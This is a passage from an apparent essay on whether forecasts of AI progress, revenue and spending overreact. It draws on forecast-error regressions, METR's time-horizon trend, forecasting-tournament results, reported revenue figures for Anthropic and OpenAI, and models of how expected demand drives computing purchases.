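| Human analysts | +0.114 | −0.003 | 1.99 |
| Ridge regression | +0.006 | −0.606 | 4.01 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.058 | −0.233 | 2.09 |
| Random forest | +0.044 | −0.237 | 2.08 |

At two years, the software appears to overreact far more than people do, even though it has no emotions, so a negative slope cannot prove a psychological bias. Frank and colleagues suggest that apparent biases may even be a sign of statistical sophistication, but their figures count against this. At one year, where the slopes are close to zero, all three methods were more accurate than the analysts. At two years, where the slopes are strongly negative, all three were less accurate, and ridge regression, which had the steepest slope, had twice the analysts' squared error.

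In their formula, more shrinkage pushes the slope upwards, towards underreaction, so their theory doesn't make shrinkage a cause of overreaction either. The negative slopes come from noise in the data, which the forecaster in the model responds to because she looks only at the latest signal. If she used the whole history of signals correctly and didn't shrink anything, her revisions would not predict her errors.

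*Belief Distortions, Asset Prices, and Unemployment Fluctuations* (Lee, 2026) provides a counterexample. Lee trained a neural network, also with shrinkage built in, to forecast the earnings growth of large American companies from 2005 to 2023. The network's revisions did not predict its errors, whereas analysts' forecasts overreacted. Software of this kind is a fairer standard than a slope of exactly zero because it has to learn from the same limited data as people do.

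### The level of the forecast

Many forecasters publish a number once and never revise it. Economists can still test such forecasts by regressing the forecast error on the forecast itself. A negative slope means that unusually high forecasts are too high and unusually low ones are too low. This test can also detect an extreme view that a forecaster formed years ago and has kept, which the revision test would miss.

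The best-known evidence comes from analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings growth over the next three to five years. In their work on stock returns, Bordalo and colleagues sorted American companies into ten groups by these forecasts every December from 1981 to 2015. Analysts expected earnings to grow by 38 per cent a year in the top group and 4 per cent in the bottom. The optimism had some basis, since earnings per share in the top group had typically risen from $1 to $1.56 over the previous three years. Growth then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts sharply, mostly within a year. Shares in the top group returned 3 per cent on average in the year after the sorting, against 15 per cent for the bottom group.

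Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, combined the forecasts for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. High forecasts for the whole index also led to disappointment, and they preceded an investment cycle. When expected long-term growth rose by one standard deviation, growth in the ratio of investment to existing capital was 3 per cent higher than usual over the following year. It fell back sharply two years later, and the predictable part of the disappointment accounted for the whole reversal. Bordalo and colleagues say they cannot prove that the beliefs caused the cycle. Halperin and Mazlish find a similar boom and bust across their wider set of countries, but it follows changes in short-term expectations more closely than those in long-term expectations.

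Many analysts work for banks that sell services to the companies they cover, which gives them a reason to make flattering forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues answer that this flattery is probably stable, so it raises all forecasts without making them rise and fall. They add that companies receive high forecasts after two or three years of good surprises, which suggests that analysts are responding to news. This answer is convincing for four decades of large companies but less so for AI, because the fees from a record share sale give banks more reason to flatter just when forecasts are rising.

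Correct forecasts can also look too high when they allow for a rare event that has not happened yet. Suppose a company earns 100 in an ordinary year but has a 10 per cent chance each year of a breakthrough that would raise this to 500. The correct forecast is 140. The chance of five years passing without a breakthrough is 59 per cent, and in that case all five forecasts would look 40 too high. The revision test has the same weakness. If good news raises the chance of a breakthrough to 20 per cent, the forecast should rise by 40 to 180, and another ordinary year would then produce an error of −80.

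Forecasts that correctly allow for a rare event can look wrong if the event doesn't happen during the period studied. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso, because investors expected a devaluation for years before it came in 1976. The problem can also hide mistakes, since people who ignore a small chance of collapse look accurate until it happens. Bordalo and colleagues had data on thousands of companies over 35 years, so they could count the breakthroughs that occurred and show that analysts expect too many companies to become the next Google. Researchers can't do this for AI as a whole, because there is only one case and it isn't over.

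### From expectations to investment

Economists survey finance chiefs to find out whether forecasts affect spending, because these executives help decide how much their companies invest. The economists first check whether expected profits predict planned and actual investment, allowing for other influences such as share prices. They then check whether the errors in those expectations follow a pattern, such as too much optimism after a few good years.

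Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer took this approach in *Expectations and Investment*. According to Bordalo and colleagues, they found that finance chiefs' optimism about profits over the next twelve months raised investment at their companies, and that it mattered far more than share returns did. Later work used the same kind of forecast to estimate a model of the economy and found that overreaction was an important cause of swings in companies' investment. Lee finds something similar for hiring. After good news specific to them, companies with overoptimistic forecasts hired too many people, and their share prices rose too far, then fell as earnings disappointed. However, Lee measures the optimism of stock analysts and assumes that managers shared it.

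All such results are hard to interpret because a real improvement in a company's prospects raises both optimism and investment. To show that optimism caused the investment, an economist has to isolate the part of it that the prospects did not justify. That requires the error tests above, so the same uncertainties apply.

### Forecasting in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the researcher can create the series herself. Participants see numbers from a process with a known ρ and forecast the next ones, and she compares their answers with the correct forecasts. If ρ is 0.5 and participants respond to each new value as though ρ were 0.7, she has measured their overreaction directly. She doesn't have to wait years for outcomes, and participants have no clients to please. She also knows whether the process contains rare events, so they can't mislead her.

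Banerjee and colleagues report that Afrouzi and colleagues found more overreaction at longer horizons in their experiments, which matches the survey data. The experiments also showed more overreaction to less persistent series, but Banerjee and colleagues did not find this pattern in analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure. Results from an artificial series may not carry over to professionals who know an industry. Experiments also measure a general human tendency, so they cannot show how much investors in 2026 have overestimated AI.

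### A test for AI

To apply these methods to AI, someone would have to put the same precise questions to the same people every quarter. Many existing forecasts are unsuitable because they concern a moving target, such as revenue "three years from now", or a threshold whose wording changes. A revision is meaningful only if both forecasts refer to the same outcome. Three kinds of outcome would cover progress, revenue and spending:

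| Forecast to collect each quarter | What would settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon of any public model at the end of 2028 | The first estimate published by a named organisation, using a method fixed in advance | Researchers re-estimate time horizons, and tests can run out of long enough tasks |
| Revenue of each large AI developer in calendar year 2028 | Audited accounts | Companies define run rates differently, so these cannot replace annual revenue |
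| Capital expenditure of each hyperscaler in 2028 | Company accounts | Totals include projects unrelated to AI |

Suppose a forecaster says in December 2026 that a developer's 2028 revenue will be $100 billion, and raises this to $150 billion a year later. If revenue turns out to be $120 billion, the researcher has one observation, in which an upward revision of 50 per cent was followed by an outcome 20 per cent below the new forecast. Because revenue is growing so fast, the researcher should use percentage changes or logarithms, or else the largest companies and latest years would dominate the results.

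The panel should include the people who make spending decisions, stock analysts, and forecasters with no financial interest in AI. Their answers should be anonymous. If only the analysts were too optimistic, incentives would be the likely reason. Respondents should also make their forecasts afresh in each round, because professional forecasters often leave a number unchanged for long periods and then revise it by a large amount.

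Each participant should assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, including a breakthrough or a collapse, so that a researcher can later distinguish a bad forecast from a sensible allowance for a rare event. A statistical program should also make forecasts on the same dates from the same public data. If the program made the same mistakes as the panel, the cause would more likely be scarce data than human overreaction.

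To link beliefs to the boom, the researcher would also need the dates and sizes of data-centre commitments and hiring plans, and the forecasts managers used when they approved them. Companies rarely publish those forecasts. Analysts' forecasts are a poor substitute, because a manager may have been more cautious than the market or reacting to a competitor.

Even a perfect survey would produce evidence slowly. In the worked example with a slope of −0.31, a researcher would need about 50 independent yearly observations to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the slope from zero. A forecaster who predicted AI revenue three years ahead every December from 2019 to 2023 would have only five completed forecasts by the end of 2026. Those forecasts overlap, and the seven years they cover contain only two separate three-year spans. Forecasting monthly would raise the count to sixty, but the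 forecasts would cover nearly the same events.

Adding more companies to the sample helps less when their forecast errors are correlated. If a hundred companies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as that of two independent companies. Errors during an AI boom could easily be that closely correlated, since a single technical advance or a rise in interest rates affects all the companies. Older records would add other booms. For example, analysts' long-term growth forecasts go back to 1981, but they add only one technology boom of comparable size, the dot-com boom.

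A researcher could get more from the data by comparing companies within the same quarter, as economists often do with analysts' forecasts. This might show that forecasters overreact to good news about one developer relative to another. But an overestimate of AI that applies equally to all companies would cancel out of the comparison, and that is the error that could inflate the whole boom.

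## Whether forecasts of AI progress overshoot

Nobody has yet run a survey good enough to fully test whether forecasts of AI progress overshoot, but some forecasts have come due, and their accuracy depends on what was being forecast. Forecasts of what AI models can do have mostly been too low. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy mostly concern 2030 or later, so they have no track record yet. Some forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too high and others too low.

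### How METR fits its trend

The best-known extrapolation of capabilities comes from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. It gives each AI model more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. The model tries every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to:

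odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the odds of success are even for an 8-hour task, four to one for a 2-hour task and one to four for a 32-hour task. Four-to-one odds are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

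METR then plots the logarithms of the leading models' time horizons against their release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a human a month, if the results carry over to real work. METR (2026) puts the date at 2030, counting a month as 167 working hours.

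METR chose an exponential curve, which fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects an S-curve because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that, in a reanalysis of more recent models, an exponential, two faster curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reached month-long tasks. A METR researcher replied that the alternatives would probably fit the data from 2019 onwards badly. The analyst then refitted all four curves to that longer series and found that they still fitted about equally well.

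Forecasts that assume growth will speed up are even less certain. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses such a model to estimate when AI will automate coding. METR points out that changing the model's assumption about how quickly growth accelerates can move the estimate from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to base that assumption on.

### Why the doubling time depends on the start date

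In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times below. The last column is based on the number of doublings needed to get from 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (an Anthropic model released in November 2025), to 167 hours.

| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Month-long tasks at the new pace |
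|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The start date matters because progress sped up, so a line through recent models is steeper than one through the whole series. All three dates are earlier than METR's date of 2030. METR's first extrapolation was too low for the nine months after the original paper, when time horizons grew about sixfold. Doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by about 2.4.

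Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's new task set lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Both changes make the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and another reasonable set would give a different rate of progress.

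These differences become very large in long forecasts. By the end of 2030, the 196-day pace would produce a time horizon of about two working years, and the 89-day pace one of more than 5,000 working years. The recent pace reflects current methods, but it is based on fewer models and a short period that may have been unusually good. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and cannot keep doing so once this takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

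### Models that have outgrown the tasks

METR's estimates for the newest models depend on very few tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only five tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

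Near this limit, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR's standard method gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks on which the model did very well. METR also tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's results but lowered its time horizon to 9 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks.

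Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans probably push up the time horizons too. If some of METR's guesses are too high and others too low, the tasks that look longest will tend to be the ones it overestimated. METR thinks correcting for this might cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though it can't rule out any figure from zero to 60 per cent.

These problems have a fairly small effect on the projected dates. If every time horizon is 40 per cent too high, correcting the error lowers the trend line without changing its slope. If time horizons double every 196 days, that correction delays the projected date for month-long tasks by about three months, whereas starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2024 delays it by 17 months. The same reasoning answers part of Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the small, biased sample of people METR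 timed. If those people were equally slow on every task, the trend's level would be wrong but its pace would be unaffected. Errors that grow with task length are more serious, and METR acknowledges that they could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Transformer's other main criticism, that the tasks are unrealistic, matters more for forecasting revenue. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, while month-long projects usually require working with other people. METR also estimates that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even if the 50% time horizon reached a month, a company could not necessarily hand a month's work to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time.

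### How forecasts of capabilities turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, to predict events and later checks the answers. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

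| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results all stem from the same advances in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be. Still, the forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

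Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but had no clear advantage over the algorithm. Although the algorithm benefited from questions about things that change slowly, and the comparison doesn't separate AI from the other subjects, the results show that judgement does not automatically improve on extrapolation.

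The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a panel of experts repeatedly since 2025. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was much too low, but the advance was smaller than it looks in percentages.

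In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that on 8 May METR estimated a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert's forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR originally estimated. Doubling every 131 days would have led to nearly 6 hours by December, and doubling every 89 days would have led to about 11 hours. The median forecast was therefore close to an extrapolation of the long-run trend that left out the recent acceleration.

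Extrapolation from a long run of data also proved too cautious about the time horizons of models working without written reasoning. Using results from 2019 to April 2026, researchers predicted that these time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tests were nearly too easy for the model, but even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028.

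Forecasts may be especially likely to underestimate progress on benchmarks. METR says that it and most other benchmark designers choose tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, so a benchmark tends to appear just before scores rise. Developers can also train models on any task that software can grade. Scores could therefore exceed forecasts for years while the models' usefulness at ordinary work improved more slowly.

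None of this settles whether forecasters underreact, because constant pessimism would also make their forecasts too low. Distinguishing the two requires data on how forecasters revise their forecasts, and most of the published results are single forecasts. The panel has revised one forecast upwards, with its experts raising their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Nobody will know for years whether that increase was too small.

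The record also consists mostly of forecasts about the next few years. Halperin and Mazlish found that forecasters of economic growth and inflation underreacted up to a year ahead and overreacted from two years on, so people could be too cautious about next year's models and too excited about those of 2035. The AI tournament does not fit this pattern neatly, since its participants forecast up to three years ahead and guessed too low. For the distant future, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The panel's underestimates so far are a reason to take those leaders more seriously, but they don't show that the leaders are right.

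### Forecasts of economic growth

Employees of AI companies expect much less economic upheaval than their leaders' speeches might suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

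The differences appear when people imagine very fast progress. The survey described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave this a probability of 14 per cent on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* lists the median growth forecasts if it happened:

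| Group | Annual growth by 2030 | Annual growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The AI experts include policy researchers as well as people from AI companies, so their answers do not represent developers alone. The economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent.

Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it how quickly AI would improve. Economists who expected modest effects mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of power and chips, and ageing populations. These economists can accept METR's trend entirely and still doubt that it will lead to unusual growth.

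Economists' growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with some of the revenue projections. If AI accounted for the whole gap between 2 and 2.5 per cent growth for five years, it would add around $800 billion to American output in 2030, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic alone to have revenue of more than $600 billion that year. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic sells worldwide and customers can pay for AI by spending less on something else. Even so, either the economists' forecasts are too low, or AI companies will have to take a great deal of money from existing businesses, or the revenue projections are too high.

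### Forecasts of revenue

Anthropic is the best case for taking steep trends seriously. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*). A naive forecast of another twelvefold rise would have put 2026 revenue at about $55 billion. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September, at most $4.6 billion of it from 2025, which leaves about $30 billion or more for the first nine months of 2026. At its October run rate, it would add about $20 billion in the last quarter. Its 2026 revenue should therefore exceed $50 billion, so the naive forecast will probably be close.

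More recent expectations may be harder to meet. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reported a forecast from unnamed sources that Anthropic's run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. The run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, an increase of 7.6 per cent a month. At that pace, it would reach about $94 billion by the end of December.

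OpenAI's figures need more care because Reuters reported two very different numbers for September 2026. On 29 September, it cited an unnamed source who said the company's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion, up more than 70 per cent since the start of July. Ten days later, it reported that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. Reuters' source said the gap came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, include sales through cloud companies such as Amazon.

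Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says that investors were using an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the growth to it when OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70 per cent. In this account, investors calculated the $70 billion themselves, whereas Reuters says that OpenAI had indicated it to them.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure of $50 billion. Revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, equivalent to about $27 billion a year. Growth of 70 per cent would bring that to about $46 billion, much closer to $50 billion than to $70 billion. If investors applied the growth rate to August's estimate, they counted much of the summer's growth twice.

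The shortfall reported in December is a separate matter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, says that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. One source said this was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of just over $60 billion. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. The quarter still had a month to run, and the estimate of the gap comes from only one source.

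OpenAI had also missed earlier targets. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) reports that the company fell short of its first-quarter revenue target and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The same article gives its 2026 revenue target as $30 billion, and OpenAI may well beat that. It began the year at an annualised $20 billion, or $5 billion a quarter. Adding the second quarter's $6.7 billion, at least as much for the third, and $12.5 billion for a fourth quarter at November's rate makes about $31 billion. The sum is approximate because OpenAI's annualised figure partly projects recent usage forward and may not match its accounts.

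OpenAI could thus exceed its target for the year and still miss its fourth-quarter outlook. We would expect this pattern if managers raised their forecast too far when sales surged after GPT-6's launch in September. But nobody has reported when OpenAI set the fourth-quarter outlook, and this would be only one possible case of overreaction. Companies also set some targets high to push their staff, so a missed target doesn't prove that managers expected to meet it.

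### Too low on capabilities, too high on profits

Forecasters could be underestimating AI progress while investors overestimate what companies will earn from AI models. The two groups are mostly different people forecasting different things, and competition can keep profits low however good the models become.

The profit forecasts that matter for the boom are mostly about the end of the decade, so they can't be checked yet. OpenAI lost about $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of roughly $13 billion, but investors in a young company often expect years of losses. Valuations vary widely, which is evidence of disagreement more than of error. In October 2026 New Constructs estimated that Anthropic was worth $150 billion, while the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in meetings with investors. The strongest reason to suspect that the optimists are wrong is evidence from other companies.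 Banerjee and colleagues found that consensus forecasts of earnings three or more years ahead overreact. That general tendency may not apply to Anthropic, whose revenue has so far kept up with an extraordinary trend.

The premise that forecasts of AI progress go further than the evidence supports is therefore weak for capabilities over the next year or two, where forecasters have more often underestimated progress. It is stronger for projections to 2030 and beyond because several curves fit the past equally well but lead to very different futures, not because such projections have failed. A forecaster who presents one curve as the likely outcome claims more than the data can support. The premise remains a reasonable suspicion for forecasts of profits.

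Persuading forecasters to be more conservative about AI capabilities might even make investors' mistakes worse, because in the diagnostic model, people overreact only to surprises. If forecasters keep predicting too little progress, each new AI model will be better than expected, and investors may raise their profit forecasts by more than it justifies.

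## How beliefs about AI progress turn into spending and hiring

The claim that forecasts of AI progress drive spending assumes a series of steps, any of which can fail. Someone forecasts better AI, investors conclude that AI developers will earn more, and they pay more for a developer's shares. The developer can then raise more money by selling shares and borrowing, and it spends the money on computing capacity and staff.

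### From a forecast to a contract

Anthropic's listing followed this sequence closely. In October 2026 the company was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, based partly on its own forecast that revenue would reach $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). That was about four times its annualized revenue from the latest quarter. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, less than the company had hoped for, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* reports. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the need to secure computing power as one of the main reasons for listing now.

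So far, though, customers have paid for most of Anthropic's computing. Mowshowitz notes that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion. The investors' money mainly lets it sign bigger contracts for later years. Infobae's *A seis días de salir a bolsa, director de Anthropic dijo que* (2026) reports that Amodei describes cash as a cushion between the capacity he orders and the demand that turns up.

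Borrowing is a less developed link between beliefs about AI progress and spending. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic hopes for an investment-grade credit rating and would like to use debt at some point (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its bonds were one notch below that grade in October. A high share price doesn't guarantee a good rating, because lenders mostly worry about the worst outcomes.

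The contracts are hard to undo. An early version of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments, about 80 per cent of which the company owed whether or not customers used the capacity. Its agreement with Amazon alone commits it to at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, according to Hindustan Times. Some deals are more flexible. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for chips under an agreement that runs into 2029, but it can leave from early 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Under the firmer contracts, a company can still be paying for capacity years after its managers have abandoned the forecast that led them to buy it.

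### Choosing capacity before demand is known

In February 2026 Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he decides how much computing capacity to buy. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he would have to reserve capacity for that date almost immediately. But if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, or grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He therefore bought enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, accepting that he might have to turn customers away.

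Patel found this odd, because Amodei also thought there was an even chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel argued that anyone who believed that should buy as much computing power as possible. Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about how soon customers would pay for it. He said revenue might reach the trillions one or two years after that point, or conceivably five.

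Amodei's spending complicates the premise that forecasts of AI progress drive investment. His forecast of AI abilities is among the most aggressive in the industry, yet he ordered far less computing power than it seemed to justify, because his orders depend on a separate and more cautious forecast of revenue. Forecasts of abilities probably still matter, since he would presumably order less if he expected progress to stop. But a bad quarter of sales might change his orders more than learning that powerful AI was two years further off.

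Amodei's caution turned out to be expensive. In May 2026 he said that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth and had seen 80-fold, according to VentureBeat. The 80-fold figure is an annualised rate based on a single quarter, in which revenue and usage roughly tripled (tripling four times gives 81). Fortune (2026) reports that a capacity shortage pushed the company to rent a data centre from a rival, Elon Musk. Anthropic usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but it later bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO* (2026).

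Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, then rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the filing it made that autumn. Commitments would rise if managers acted on higher forecasts, but they would also rise if the company simply had more customers, and forecasts and customer numbers both increased in the same months.

A week before the listing, Amodei still said that Anthropic tends to buy on the low side. He was addressing potential shareholders, who would find that reassuring, and he meant low compared with internal projections that outsiders cannot see. He had made a similar claim in December 2025, when he said that some competitors were taking unwise risks (Storyboard18, *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble as competition with OpenAI*, 2025).

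### When demand arrives a year late

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example that shows why timing matters so much. A developer pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay it $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion, ignoring salaries and other costs. Each dollar of computing therefore supports $1.50 of revenue.

Suppose a developer with these economics has revenue of $50 billion in year 1 and expects it to triple each year, to $150 billion in year 2 and $450 billion in year 3. It needs $100 billion of computing for year 2 and $300 billion for year 3, and it must sign both contracts before it sees any of year 2's sales. If demand arrives a year late, revenue will be $50 billion in year 2 and $150 billion in year 3. The developer could instead order half as much computing, enough to support revenue of $75 billion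 in year 2 and $225 billion in year 3.

| Order | Computing bill, years 2 and 3 | Total profit if demand is on time | Total profit if demand is a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $100bn + $300bn | $200bn | −$200bn |
| Half | $50bn + $150bn | $100bn | $0 |

If the developer places the full order and its customers arrive in the predicted numbers but a year late, it loses $200 billion. If it places the half order, it breaks even if they are late and gives up $100 billion if they are on time.

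The full order has the higher expected profit only if demand has more than a two-thirds chance of arriving on time. At 60 per cent, the expected profit is $40 billion from the full order and $60 billion from the half order. At 70 per cent, it is $80 billion from the full order and $70 billion from the half order. A forecast that slightly exaggerated the chance, from 60 to 70 per cent, could therefore lead a manager to double the company's spending.

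Real choices are less stark, because a developer can order an amount in between and use idle computers for research. Amodei said that a company which overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of computing left for training. But a company that can't cover its losses may fail before the late customers arrive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its revenue depends on usage while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

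### Working backwards from spending to beliefs

Managers rarely publish the forecasts behind their spending, so economists have tried to infer them from the spending itself. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These firms spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace the equipment that wore out that year, and that 25 per cent of equipment wears out each year, which implies that the firms owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.

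In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If AI has made the sector *m* times as productive, the firms want *m* times as much equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they have to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock. The actual and projected spending for those years comes to $2,452 billion:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*]

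The solution is *m* ≈ 2.7, so the spending makes sense only if managers expect AI to make their sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would add a total of about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. For comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise the productivity of the whole economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The number is rough. Spending in 2027 makes up 44 per cent of the total, and Wachter and Wachter had to estimate it because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. The 2022 figure also includes items such as Amazon's warehouses. Calculated separately for each firm, the number ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Firms that shared one view of AI might have more similar numbers, so the spread suggests that something besides a common forecast of AI progress affects how much each one builds.

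This method cannot test for extrapolation, because it infers beliefs from spending instead of measuring them independently, and the outcomes are not yet known. It assumes that managers invest until the last dollar just breaks even given their beliefs, so any amount of spending implies some belief that would justify it. If the five firms had spent twice as much out of panic, the formula would have implied that they expected productivity to rise nearly fivefold.

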